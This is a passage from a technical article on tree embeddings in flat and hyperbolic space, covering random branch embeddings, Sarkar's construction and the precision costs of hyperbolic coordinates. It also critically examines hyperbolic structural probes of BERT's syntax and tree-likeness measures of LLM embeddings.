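A network or a probe can therefore recover the tree from a random branch embedding even when the embedding's distances are quite inaccurate. Once it has the correct edges, it can count those on the path between any two nodes to get their exact tree distance. Only a mechanism that has to read a long distance directly from two vectors needs that distance to be accurate to within half an edge.

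### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Logarithmic growth in dimension is familiar from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It states that any n points in Euclidean space can be mapped linearly into on the order of log n/ε² dimensions while preserving every distance to within a factor of 1 + ε. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) recounts that a random matrix with Gaussian entries achieves this with positive probability.

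Applying this same map to the exact Pythagorean embedding gives a random branch embedding. The exact embedding puts each edge along its own coordinate axis, and the map multiplies every point by a d × (n − 1) matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The matrix sends each axis to one of its columns, which is an independent random branch vector for that edge. The proof above amounts to the lemma with a fixed tolerance, since squared distances of 1 and 2 can be told apart whenever the relative error is below a third.

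Getting all pairs right to within half an edge takes more dimensions. The tolerance is then 1/(2m), where m is the length of the longest path, and the same union bound gives roughly 32m² ln n dimensions.

Another map might do better than random branches, but not by much in general. Larsen and Nelson (2016) prove in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that, for nearly all useful values of ε, some sets of n points need on the order of log n/ε² dimensions, even if the map is nonlinear. Those sets need not come from trees, but an earlier result by Alon, cited in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014), applies directly to a star. The points 0, e₁, …, eₙ embed a star with n leaves exactly, and any map that preserves their distances to within ε needs on the order of log n/(ε² log(1/ε)) dimensions, or n if that is smaller. Random branches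 are therefore close to the best possible for a star.

Jain closes the remaining gap for general point sets. For n points in D dimensions, the smallest number of dimensions guaranteed to suffice is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of D, n − 1 and log(2 + ε²n)/ε². The improvement matters when ε is small, as it is on long paths. Jain achieves it by repeatedly halving the dimension with a map fitted to the particular points. The branch vectors then depend on the whole tree, so the main convenience of drawing each one independently is lost.

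Fewer than log n dimensions can be enough for a tree with n nodes if the embedding only has to show which nodes share an edge. Altschuler, Dodos and colleagues show this in *A universal threshold for geometric embeddings of trees* (2025), where they place nodes so that two lie within distance 1 exactly when an edge joins them. They also give each edge an independent random vector and position each node by summing the vectors along its path from the root, but they draw the vectors uniformly from a ball and add a little Gaussian noise. For large trees with a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node, 64 log n/log log n dimensions suffice.

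In so few dimensions the union bound fails, because there can be about n pairs at distance 2 and each is too likely to have an error. Altschuler and colleagues instead use the Lovász local lemma, which applies because the errors of two pairs can be dependent only if their paths share an edge. The lemma guarantees that some draw has no errors, but a typical draw may still have one. They also show that complete trees cannot fit in fewer than ½ log n/log log n dimensions. We can choose at least half of the nodes so that no two share an edge, and balls of radius ½ around these nodes cannot overlap. These balls must all fit inside a ball around the root whose radius is only about the depth of the tree, and in too few dimensions that ball has too little volume.

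The limit on neighbours is essential because the number of dimensions a star needs grows with log n. Its leaves must all lie within distance 1 of the root and more than 1 from each other, and by the same volume argument, d dimensions can hold at most 3^d leaves.

### A short sentence and a large binary tree

The dependency tree of "The dog chased a cat" has five nodes and a longest path of four edges. A complete binary tree with 19 levels below the root has 1,048,575 nodes and a longest path of 38 edges.

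| Aim | Branches | Dimensions for the sentence | Dimensions for the binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact squared distances | Orthogonal | 4 | 1,048,574 |
| Typical error of half an edge on the longest path | Random | 128 | 11,552 |
| Correct minimum spanning tree in 99% of draws | Random | 52 | 170 |

The last row comes from the spanning-tree bound, so smaller numbers may also work. For the sentence, four orthogonal directions give every distance exactly, while random branches take 13 times as many dimensions just to get the edges right reliably. In 64 dimensions, the minimum spanning tree is correct in at least 99.7% of draws, but the squared distance between the two articles still has a typical error of 0.71.

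Random branches greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed to encode the binary tree. Increasing the number of nodes about 200,000-fold only about triples the dimensions needed for a correct spanning tree. At d = 1,024, even the stricter threshold test succeeds on all 550 billion pairs in more than 97% of draws. Distances between far-apart leaves are inaccurate at that size, with a typical error of 1.7 edges. Reducing the typical error to half an edge takes more than 11,000 dimensions, which is still about a ninetieth of the number needed for an exact encoding. If every pair has to be accurate at once, most of the saving disappears, since the union bound then gives about 640,000 dimensions.

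Whether random branches save dimensions when encoding distances depends on the tree's shape. For the typical pair of nodes, they need fewer dimensions than an exact encoding only if 8m² is smaller than n − 1, where m is the number of edges in the longest path. This requires a tree with many nodes but short paths. A complete binary tree first meets the condition at 11 levels below the root, when it has 4,095 nodes. A chain never meets it, because its longest path has n − 1 edges.

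For edges alone, at the same 99% standard, random branches start to save dimensions at about 80 nodes for a chain and about 120 for a star. Ordinary sentences are shorter than that, so if a network does use random branches for grammar, saving dimensions within a single sentence is unlikely to be the reason.

### Building the embedding from local information

A better reason is that random branches are easy to build. Coenen and colleagues point out that the construction needs only "local" information. Placing a node requires only its parent's position and a random vector, whereas an orthogonal branch has to be perpendicular to every other branch in the tree.

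They also describe an iterative version. Every node starts at a random position and gets its own fixed random vector. At each step, every child moves closer to the sum of its parent's current position and the child's own vector. The root stays where it is, so its children settle first, then their children, and so on down the tree. If each node moves halfway to its target at every step, its remaining error halves each time once its parent has settled. The result is a random branch embedding, and each node's update uses only the edge to its parent.

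This makes it plausible that a transformer could learn such an embedding. Attention, which passes information between words, could bring a head word's vector to its dependent. A layer adds its output to the existing vector, so it could in principle perform one step of the embedding by adding the head's vector to the dependent's.

To move a word towards its head, BERT would first have to identify the head. Coenen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a dependency joins two words from all of BERT-base's attention weights for the pair. It was 85.8% accurate on a balanced set. So BERT's attention weights contain much of the necessary information, although this doesn't show that BERT uses it to move words towards their heads.

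Each occurrence of a word would also need its own branch vector. If the vector depended only on the word's identity, two occurrences of "the" would share it, and it would cancel just as a shared "article" direction does.

The procedure also leaves out training, which is a larger omission. It starts from a known tree and an update rule written by hand. A language model starts with neither, and gradient descent changes its weights to predict text better, not to bring children closer to their parents. The procedure does not show that such training would produce the update rule.

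Research on how hierarchical structure emerges during training has so far found other mechanisms. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) solves the learning dynamics exactly for deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without nonlinearities. When the training data are hierarchical, the solution explains how the network comes to separate the categories hierarchically. However, the network learns one fixed hierarchy, while a parser has to build a new tree for each sentence.

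Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to language models in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers from scratch to memorise the edges of a fixed graph. One graph was a tree in which many paths of equal length lead out from the root. The training data contained every edge, but complete root-to-leaf paths for only some of the leaves. The models then found the paths to the other leaves, even on very large trees. The researchers also found node embeddings that reflected distances across many edges, even when the training data contained no paths.

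They argue that the usual explanations, such as supervision or limited capacity, do not account for this. In a simplified two-layer model, they trace it to how training tends to favour the leading eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are joined. Each eigenvector describes a pattern across the whole graph, whereas a random branch embedding gives every edge its own independent vector. The result therefore supports the idea that networks learn tree distances without being taught them, but not that they do so with random branches.

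## What does hyperbolic space offer a tree that flat space does not?

Using random branches in flat space saves dimensions but introduces errors. Hyperbolic space saves far more dimensions, since any finite tree fits into just two, and the unsquared distances can be made as close to proportional to the tree distances as desired. However, deep trees can need high numerical precision, with coordinates hundreds of bits long.

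### Negative curvature and the Poincaré ball

On a flat plane, a circle of radius r has circumference 2πr. The circumference is larger on a negatively curved surface, which is saddle-shaped around every point. The hyperbolic plane has constant negative curvature, set to −1 by convention, and a circle of radius r on it has circumference 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (e^r − e^(−r))/2. At radius 1 this is 7.4, compared with 6.3 on a flat plane. At radius 10 it is about 69,000, compared with 63. A binary tree needs this exponential growth in space because its number of nodes doubles at every level.

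No flat map can show the hyperbolic plane with all its lengths correct. The Poincaré ball is a map that keeps angles correct and gives up lengths. It shows the whole of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is a disk. A short step at the point x is longer than it looks by a factor of 2/(1 − ‖x‖²). The factor is 2 at the centre and about 100 at ‖x‖ = 0.99, and the boundary is infinitely far away. Shortest paths bend towards the centre, where the factor is smaller. On the map they are diameters, or arcs of circles that meet the boundary at right angles. The distance between two points is

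d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) )

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh r = (e^r + e^(−r))/2. When y is the centre, this reduces to ln((1 + ‖x‖)/(1 − ‖x‖)). A point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre therefore has norm tanh(r/2), which is 0.46 at r = 1, 0.987 at r = 5 and 0.99991 at r = 10.

### The route through the centre

Take two points at distance r from the centre, with an angle θ between them. The formula becomes

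sinh(d/2) = sinh(r) · sin(θ/2)

In flat space the same rule holds without the two sinh functions: d/2 = r sin(θ/2). When r is large, sinh r is close to e^r/2, and taking logarithms gives

d ≈ 2r + 2 ln sin(θ/2)

The route through the centre has length 2r. The second term is negative and does not depend on r, so the direct route is shorter by a fixed amount, whereas in flat space it is shorter by a fixed fraction. A tree has no shortcut, because the only route between two siblings runs through their parent. Hyperbolic space comes close to this when the edges are long.

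A star with ten leaves can be placed with its root at the centre of the disk and its leaves at r = 20, spaced 36 degrees apart. Each edge has length 20, so any two leaves should be 40 apart, the combined length of the two edges between them.

| Angle between leaves | Hyperbolic distance | In edges | Flat plane, in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 37.65 | 1.88 | 0.62 |
| 72° | 38.94 | 1.95 | 1.18 |
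| 108° | 39.58 | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| 144° | 39.90 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 180° | 40.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The distortion is 40/37.65, or about 1.06. In the flat plane, the same arrangement has a distortion of 3.24, whatever the length of the edges. In the hyperbolic plane, longer edges reduce the star's distortion, from 2.81 with edges of length 1 to 1.31 at length 5 and 1.01 at length 100.

### Sarkar's construction

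The star has only one fork. Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, showed how to repeat the arrangement at every node of a tree. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, give it as an algorithm for the Poincaré disk, with a chosen edge length τ:

1. Put the root at the centre and its children at distance τ from it, in evenly spaced directions. On the map they lie on a circle of radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1).
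2. Pick a node that already has a position but whose children do not. Apply the hyperbolic reflection that moves this node to the centre. Reflections preserve all hyperbolic distances, so its parent lands at distance τ.
3. If the node has k neighbours, divide the full circle into k equal directions, starting with the parent's. Put the children at distance τ in the other k − 1 directions.
4. Reflect back, which carries the children to their final positions, and repeat from step 2 until every node has one.

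Every edge has length τ, and the running time grows linearly with the size of the tree. In a flat plane, this procedure would soon make different subtrees collide. Sarkar prevents collisions by drawing a cone around each edge at each end, narrow enough that cones at the same node do not overlap. If the cones have half-angle α and the edge is longer than −2 ln tan(α/2), the perpendicular bisector of the edge lies entirely inside both cones. In flat space, the bisector would leave any cone narrower than a half-plane. A child's descendants all lie beyond that edge's bisector, so the subtrees of different children stay in separate cones.

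The tree is therefore the minimum spanning tree of its points, so the step Hewitt and Manning use to recover a parse would return every edge correctly.

Bounding the error in the longer distances requires one more condition, that neighbouring cones at every node are separated by an angle of at least 2β. A shortcut past a node then saves less than ν = −2 ln tan(β/2), however far its two ends are from the node. A path of m edges passes through m − 1 intermediate nodes, so the hyperbolic distance between its ends is at most mτ and at least mτ − (m − 1)ν. The fraction lost is therefore less than ν/τ for a path of any length. Sarkar concludes that the distortion is at most 1 + ε once every edge is longer than ν(1 + ε)/ε.

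Edges of length 5 are enough to embed the tree for "the dog chased a cat yesterday" in the hyperbolic plane with a distortion of 1.03. The verb's three dependents are placed 120 degrees apart, and each article lies beyond its noun on the same line from the verb. "Dog" and "cat" are 1.94 edge lengths apart instead of 2, and the two articles are 3.94 apart instead of 4. This embedding uses two dimensions, whereas an exact Pythagorean embedding of the sentence needs five.

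Sarkar's guarantee is for unsquared hyperbolic distance, so it does not carry over directly to hyperbolic probes that fit the squared distance, such as the one in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021).

### The cost in precision

A point at distance r from the centre is about 2e^(−r) from the boundary of the ball. At r = 20 the gap is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is smaller than 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so if a leaf of the ten-leaf star lies on a coordinate axis, its coordinate rounds to exactly 1. This puts the leaf on the boundary, where the distance formula divides by zero.

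Even with 64-bit numbers, the usable radius is still only about 38. *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning* (Mishne, Wan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a point with norm 1 − 10^(−k) is at a distance of about 2.3k + 0.7 from the origin, so each extra decimal digit adds only 2.3 to the radius. The leaves of the star fit within this limit, but a child placed straight beyond a leaf would be at radius 40, which is out of range. *Tempered Calculus for ML* (2024) notes that the range of Euclidean coordinates, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of digits.

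The Lorentz model, another map of hyperbolic space, uses large coordinates instead of coordinates close to 1. Mishne and colleagues find that in 64-bit arithmetic it can represent points correctly only up to a radius of about 19, half the limit for the ball. *sHGCN* (2025) reports that in 16-bit arithmetic the Lorentz model fails for vectors longer than 5.

Even so, the Lorentz model trains better than the Poincaré ball. Near the ball's boundary, gradient steps shrink with the square of the Euclidean distance to the boundary. At a hyperbolic radius of about 19, they are as small as the rounding error, and points stop moving. When Mishne and colleagues trained embeddings of a small simulated tree, the worst-case distortion was 4.05 in the Poincaré ball, 2.45 in the Lorentz model, and 2.32 when they stored each point as a Euclidean vector giving its direction and hyperbolic distance from the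 centre.

That last method removes the limit on the radius, but Mishne and colleagues note that computing distances can still cause numerical problems. Directions can also require more precision than 64-bit coordinates provide. At radius 40, two points one unit apart differ in direction by only about 10⁻¹⁷ radians.

No choice of coordinates can avoid this need for more bits. De Sa and colleagues argue that b bits can distinguish at most 2^b points, while the volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius. Covering a ball of radius d to a fixed accuracy therefore takes a number of bits proportional to d, compared with log d in flat space. For trees in the hyperbolic plane, they show that the bits needed per coordinate grow in proportion to (ℓ/ε) log k, where ℓ is the number of edges on the longest path and k is the largest number of neighbours. The number of bits thus grows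 linearly with path length but only logarithmically with the number of neighbours. They also construct trees for which no embedding does better.

The newest results show the same limits on real trees. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) embedded an evolutionary tree of mosses, with a longest path of 30 edges, in ten dimensions. The distortion was 9.42 with 64-bit numbers (53 bits of precision) and 1.06 with 417 bits of precision. They store each coordinate as a sum of several ordinary numbers to get the extra bits, so the method still runs on graphics processors. For bushy trees with a longest path of eight edges, 64-bit numbers were enough for distortions between 1.07 and 1.12.

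### How well does plain Euclidean distance do?

Ordinary distance in the flat plane represents distance in a tree poorly. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (2003) proves that every tree with n nodes and edges of length 1 can be embedded there with distortion of order √n, and that for some trees no lower order is possible.

In flat space with unlimited dimensions, distortion grows very slowly with the size of the tree. Lee, Naor and Peres (2007) recount two earlier results in *Trees and Markov convexity*. Bourgain proved that a complete binary tree of depth k has a distortion of order √(log k), and Matoušek proved that every tree with n nodes can be embedded with distortion of at most order √(log log n). The two bounds match for complete binary trees, where log n is proportional to k. Squaring the depth, for example from 10 levels to 100, raises Bourgain's bound by a factor of only √2.

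A random walk shows where the distortion comes from. Two walkers start at the root of a binary tree of depth 2^m and step down at random. They stay together until some point, then choose independently for their last 2^k steps. Half the time they part at the first independent choice and finish 2 · 2^k edges apart, so their separation is comparable to the number of independent steps at every scale, from k = 0 up to about m. Lee and colleagues prove that in Euclidean space, if one divides the separation at each scale by 2^k, averages its square and adds up the scales, the total cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the average squared step. In the tree, each of about m scales contributes at least a constant to this total, so a Euclidean embedding has to shrink some separations by a factor of order √m, which is Bourgain's √(log depth).

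Lee and colleagues also show that an infinite tree has a Euclidean embedding with finite distortion unless it contains arbitrarily large complete binary trees, or close copies of them.

Binary trees of any depth can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane with distortion below 1.1, using the same edge length for all of them. This is a large advantage over flat space in two dimensions, but a much smaller one in the hundreds of dimensions of a language model, where flat-space distortion is of order √(log k) for a tree of depth k, which is small for any realistic tree. De Sa and colleagues write that Euclidean space cannot match hyperbolic distortion even with unlimited dimensions. This is true only of ordinary Euclidean distance, because squared Euclidean distance reproduces the distances in every finite tree exactly.

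### Trading dimension for curvature

Lengthening a tree's edges is equivalent to increasing the strength of the curvature. An edge of length 20 in a space of curvature −1 has the same geometry as an edge of length 1 in a space of curvature −400. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) states Sarkar's construction in this form, keeping the distortion constant by scaling the curvature.

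Extra dimensions reduce the curvature needed to embed a tree, because the directions to a node's neighbours can spread over a sphere instead of a circle. The table shows this for a star with 1,000 leaves and a target distortion of 1.1. In 500 dimensions, one leaf sits at each end of every coordinate axis.

| Dimensions | Smallest angle | Edge length needed | Curvature if edges have length 1 | Bits to keep a leaf off the boundary | Distortion in flat space |
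|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36° | 63 | −4,000 | 90 | 318 |
| 3 | about 7° | 31 | −950 | 44 | 17 |
| 500 | 90° | 3.8 | −15 | 5 | 1.41 |

Further dimensions bring almost no improvement, because many directions cannot all be much more than 90 degrees apart. De Sa and colleagues find the same pattern for whole trees. The bits needed per coordinate fall in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions until there are about log k dimensions, then level off at a value proportional to ℓ/ε. Extra dimensions therefore help with bushy trees but do little for long paths.

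Their largest example uses more than 74,000 nodes of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by type. The construction needs almost 500 bits per coordinate in two dimensions, but only 32 in ten. Even in two dimensions it ranks a node's true neighbours almost perfectly, with a mean average precision of 0.989 out of 1. An earlier embedding, which Nickel and Kiela trained by gradient descent, scored 0.87 with 200 dimensions.

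These savings depend on spreading each node's edges well apart. Van Spengler and Mettes embedded a binary tree eight levels deep in ten dimensions, using 32-bit numbers and short edges of length 1.33. The distortion was 18.4 when they took the edge directions at each node from a precomputed list, and 1.64 when they chose directions that made the smallest angle between edges as large as possible.

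### Hyperbolic distance is a squared distance

Squared Euclidean distance and hyperbolic distance look like rival ways to represent a tree, but a theorem connects them. Sánchez (2011), in *On the supremal p-negative type of a finite metric space*, reports that Hjorth, Kokkendorff and Markvorsen proved that every finite set of points in hyperbolic space has strict negative type. By Schoenberg's theorem, its hyperbolic distances are then the squared distances of some Euclidean arrangement. Robertson (2023), in *Negative Type and Bi-Lipschitz Embeddings into Hilbert Space*, cites the classical result that a space embeds in a Hilbert space whenever all its finite subsets do. So there is a map F from the whole of hyperbolic space into a Hilbert space with

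d(x, y) = ‖F(x) − F(y)‖²

The reason is much the same as for trees. The distance between two nodes of a tree is the number of edges whose removal separates them. In the hyperbolic plane, the distance between two points is proportional to the amount of straight lines that pass between them. That amount depends only on the length of the segment joining the points, because hyperbolic motions preserve it. When one segment continues another, their amounts add, because a line crosses a straight path at most once. The colouring proof for trees therefore also works in the hyperbolic plane, with lines in place of edges.

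In the ten-leaf star, neighbouring leaves are 36 degrees apart in the disk and 1.883 edge lengths apart. When distances are rescaled so that each edge has length 1, F gives their branch vectors an inner product of ½(1 + 1 − 1.883) ≈ 0.059, so the angle between them is 86.6 degrees. Opposite leaves have exactly perpendicular branch vectors, because the shortest path between them runs through the root. As the edges get longer, all the angles approach 90 degrees. F therefore turns Sarkar's two-dimensional drawing into a nearly exact Pythagorean embedding.

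F matches squared Euclidean distance, so it is consistent with Bourgain's bound, which concerns unsquared distance. Bourgain also used that bound to show that the hyperbolic plane has no Euclidean embedding with bounded distortion. Because of strict negative type, the images of n points under F span n − 1 Euclidean dimensions, even if the points came from a hyperbolic plane.

Distances that fit the squared Euclidean rule may therefore fit unsquared hyperbolic distance almost as well. To tell the two apart, we have to check how many dimensions the points occupy or what kind of map produces them from a network's activations.

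## Do hyperbolic probes show that a network's representations are curved?

The success of hyperbolic probes does not show that BERT's representations are curved. Hyperbolic probes recover more of BERT's parse trees than linear flat probes do, but flat probes with an ordinary nonlinearity recover just as much, and the hyperbolic probe for depth is a flat probe written in different notation.

### A probe inside the Poincaré ball

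Chen and colleagues kept Hewitt and Manning's treebank, models and main baselines, and changed the space in which the probe measures distance. A matrix P first reduces each activation h to 64 numbers. The exponential map then places the result in the Poincaré ball. It keeps the vector's direction and puts the point at a hyperbolic distance of twice the vector's length from the centre:

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

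A second matrix Q acts inside the ball through Möbius multiplication, the hyperbolic counterpart of multiplying a vector by a matrix:

Q ⊗ x = tanh( (‖Qx‖/‖x‖) · artanh‖x‖ ) · Qx/‖Qx‖

Call the final point q. For a sentence of t words, the two training losses are

distance: (1/t²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(i, j) − d(qᵢ, qⱼ)² |

depth: (1/t) Σᵢ | depth(i) − d(qᵢ, 0)² |

Both losses square the hyperbolic distance, so Sarkar's guarantee, which is for unsquared distance, does not cover them. If a verb has k dependents, the squared rule requires each dependent to be 1 from the verb and √2 from every other dependent. The directions from the verb to any two dependents are then 81.6 degrees apart at curvature −1, and the angle is also acute at any other negative curvature. Vectors that all make the same acute angle with one another are linearly independent, so k dependents need k dimensions, exactly as in flat space.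 An exact fit to the squared loss therefore rules out the reduction in dimensions that makes hyperbolic space attractive for trees.

### Better scores on BERT, but not on the baselines

The table compares the hyperbolic probe with the linear flat probe. UUAS comes from the distance probe, and the share of correctly identified roots comes from the depth probe.

| Source of the vectors | UUAS, flat | UUAS, hyperbolic | Root found, flat (%) | Root found, hyperbolic (%) |
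|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The first two rows are controls, whose vectors carry little or no syntactic information. If the hyperbolic distance probe were just a better parser, it should also beat the flat probe on these, but it does slightly worse on both. When Chen and colleagues added a recurrent layer in front of the probes, which let them learn to parse, UUAS on ELMo's layer 0 rose to 68.4 for the flat probe and 74.1 for the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic probe's improvement on BERT is therefore not a sign of general parsing ability.

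The improvement is larger on long sentences, and the hyperbolic probe recovers more of the relations that typically join distant words. This fits the idea that flat probes have trouble with deep trees. But Chen and colleagues report these breakdowns only for the linear flat probe and the hyperbolic probe, so the same pattern might appear with any nonlinear probe.

The probes differ most in two dimensions, where UUAS is 40.5 for the hyperbolic probe and 24.3 for the flat one. Both scores are lower than the 48.9 that Hewitt and Manning got by linking each word to the next, so neither probe produces a usable parse in two dimensions.

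### The depth probe is a flat probe

Substituting Chen and colleagues' formulas into one another removes the hyperbolic geometry from the depth probe. Let x = exp₀(Ph). Its length is tanh‖Ph‖, so artanh‖x‖ = ‖Ph‖. It points in the same direction as Ph, so ‖Qx‖/‖x‖ = ‖QPh‖/‖Ph‖, and Qx points in the same direction as QPh. The expression inside the tanh is then just ‖QPh‖, which gives

Q ⊗ exp₀(Ph) = tanh(‖QPh‖) · QPh/‖QPh‖ = exp₀(QPh)

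The two matrices therefore act as the single matrix QP. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that Q is theoretically redundant and that they use it mainly for numerical stability.

The exponential map puts this point at distance 2‖QPh‖ from the centre, so the depth probe predicts

d(q, 0)² = 4‖QPh‖²

With B = 2QP, this expression equals ‖Bh‖², which is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe, so a flat probe can predict every set of depths that the hyperbolic probe can.

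Yet the hyperbolic depth probe finds the root more often on all four trained layers, by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. These gains must come from fitting, for example from the starting values, the learning rate or the use of two matrices instead of one, so differences of this size can arise without any change in geometry. The flat probe's scores in the table are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published, so the two probes probably had different training set-ups.

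The equivalence does not extend to the distance between two words. Write u = QPhᵢ and v = QPhⱼ, with an angle θ between them. The hyperbolic distance d then satisfies

cosh d = cosh(2‖u‖) cosh(2‖v‖) − sinh(2‖u‖) sinh(2‖v‖) cos θ

The flat distance depends only on u − v, so adding the same vector to every activation leaves it unchanged. The hyperbolic distance also depends on how far each word lies from the origin, so the distance probe differs from a linear flat probe. But so does almost any probe that passes each word through a nonlinear function before measuring flat distance.

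### Flat probes with a nonlinearity

Chen and colleagues tested flat probes of this kind in an appendix. They used two matrices with one of three standard nonlinear functions in between (ReLU, sigmoid or tanh). These are the UUAS scores:

| Source of the vectors | Two matrices, no nonlinearity | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
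| ELMo layer 0 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word positions only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |

Without a nonlinearity, the second matrix doesn't improve the distance probe, which scores 79.9. With any of the three nonlinear functions, the flat probe does slightly better than the hyperbolic one on BERT. The rank correlation with the true distances is 0.88 for all four nonlinear probes. The improvement over a linear probe therefore doesn't require curvature.

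The hyperbolic probe is still more selective than the flat nonlinear probes. The flat probes gain about 3 points on random vectors and on ELMo's layer 0, so part of their 4-point gain on BERT may come from the probes learning to parse. The hyperbolic probe gains 1.2 points on random vectors and loses 0.9 on ELMo's layer 0. But the three off-the-shelf functions used in the flat probes are a small sample of flat nonlinear maps, and a more restricted map might be just as selective.

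Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature of the ball. Scores were best near −1 and approached the flat probe's as the curvature went to 0. The exponential map also becomes linear as the curvature goes to 0, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curvature or the nonlinearity improved the scores.

The two-dimensional probes give a reason to doubt that curvature caused most of the improvement. UUAS rises from 24.3 at curvature 0 to 38.7 at −0.1, and then only to 40.5 at −1. If the probe fits the depths, a word five edges below the root lies √5 ≈ 2.2 from the centre. At curvature −0.1, a circle of that radius is only about 9% longer than it would be in flat space, so 14.4 of the 16.2 points gained would come with a nearly flat space. But the probe fits poorly in two dimensions, so the points may lie farther out, where curvature matters more.

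The same kind of probe also helps with a task that involves no parse tree. When Chen and colleagues used it to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, it raised accuracy from 81.7% to 84.9% at BERT-base's layer 9 and from 83.5% to 84.2% at layer 10. They describe sentiment as a hierarchy with a positive and a negative root, but the training data have only two labels. The gain therefore suggests that the nonlinear map helps for reasons other than the extra room that hyperbolic space provides for trees.

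They suggest that the geometry of BERT's syntax may be closer to a Poincaré ball than to Euclidean space, but write that "we cannot conclude that the syntactic subspaces are indeed hyperbolic". Their appendix gives good reason for this caution.

### Other nonlinear and hyperbolic probes

A probe can gain several points of UUAS without making any new tree available. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the flat squared distance D² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with one from a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

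2 − 2 exp(−D²/2σ²)

White and colleagues tested it on the final layer of multilingual BERT in six languages. Combined with regularisation, it improved UUAS in all of them, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. The new distance increases whenever D increases, so for any given B, it leaves the minimum spanning tree and the UUAS unchanged, just as taking a square root does. A linear probe that used the B from the RBF probe would recover the same trees, so the gain must come from a better B found during training.

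White and colleagues describe a likely mechanism. The kernel's gradient fades to zero at large distances, so training concentrates on nearby words, and UUAS scores only the nearest links. The squared distance also never exceeds 2, so it cannot match long tree distances. As one would expect, the rank correlation, which covers all distances, improved in only three of the six languages and got worse in the other three. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the nonlinear probes and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT. The monotonicity argument applies to any probe with this kernel.

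Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov (2021), in *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT*, trained hyperbolic probes without squaring, the case Sarkar's theorem covers. They tried the exponential map and two other ways of moving vectors into the ball. On an English Universal Dependencies corpus, the best UUAS was between 78.5 and 78.8 for the hyperbolic probes and 79.2 for the linear flat probe. Rank correlation was higher for the hyperbolic probes, at about 0.84 against 0.81. The hyperbolic probes did better in low dimensions, but the results were similar above 16 dimensions.

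Auyespek and colleagues take this as confirmation that hyperbolic space fits trees better. But they are again comparing a nonlinear probe with a linear one, and the nonlinear probe no longer scores higher on UUAS. Their loss also rules out the long edges that Sarkar's construction relies on, because it sets the target length of each edge to 1 at curvature −1, with no scale factor. If three dependents are each at distance 1 from their verb, they cannot all be more than 1.79 apart, but the tree requires 2. So the experiment doesn't fully test how well hyperbolic space can represent parses.

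### Measuring tree-likeness without a probe

Researchers can also use Gromov's four-point test to check, without a probe, whether the distances between a model's vectors behave like distances in a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives the sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For "the", "dog", "a" and "cat" in the example sentence, the sums are 2, 6 and 6. The hyperbolicity δ is half the gap between the two largest sums, so it is 0 for every tree. Researchers usually divide δ by the largest distance in the set to remove the effect of scale.

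*Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B and colleagues, 2024) applies the test to token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. For LLaMA and Gemma models, 2δ divided by the largest distance, calculated for each prompt, averaged between 0.06 and 0.12. Yang and colleagues compare this with 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for random graphs and 0 for trees, and conclude that the embeddings are strongly tree-like.

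The measurements lack a comparison with a flat cloud of points in the same number of dimensions. Random points in a high-dimensional flat space are all nearly the same distance apart, like the leaves of a star-shaped tree, so the three sums are nearly equal. For Gaussian points in 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA-7B, a typical set of four points scores about 0.01 on the same measure. The highest score among many sets, which is what δ normally records, is several times larger and close to the range measured for the embeddings. A low score in so many dimensions is therefore weak evidence of a tree.

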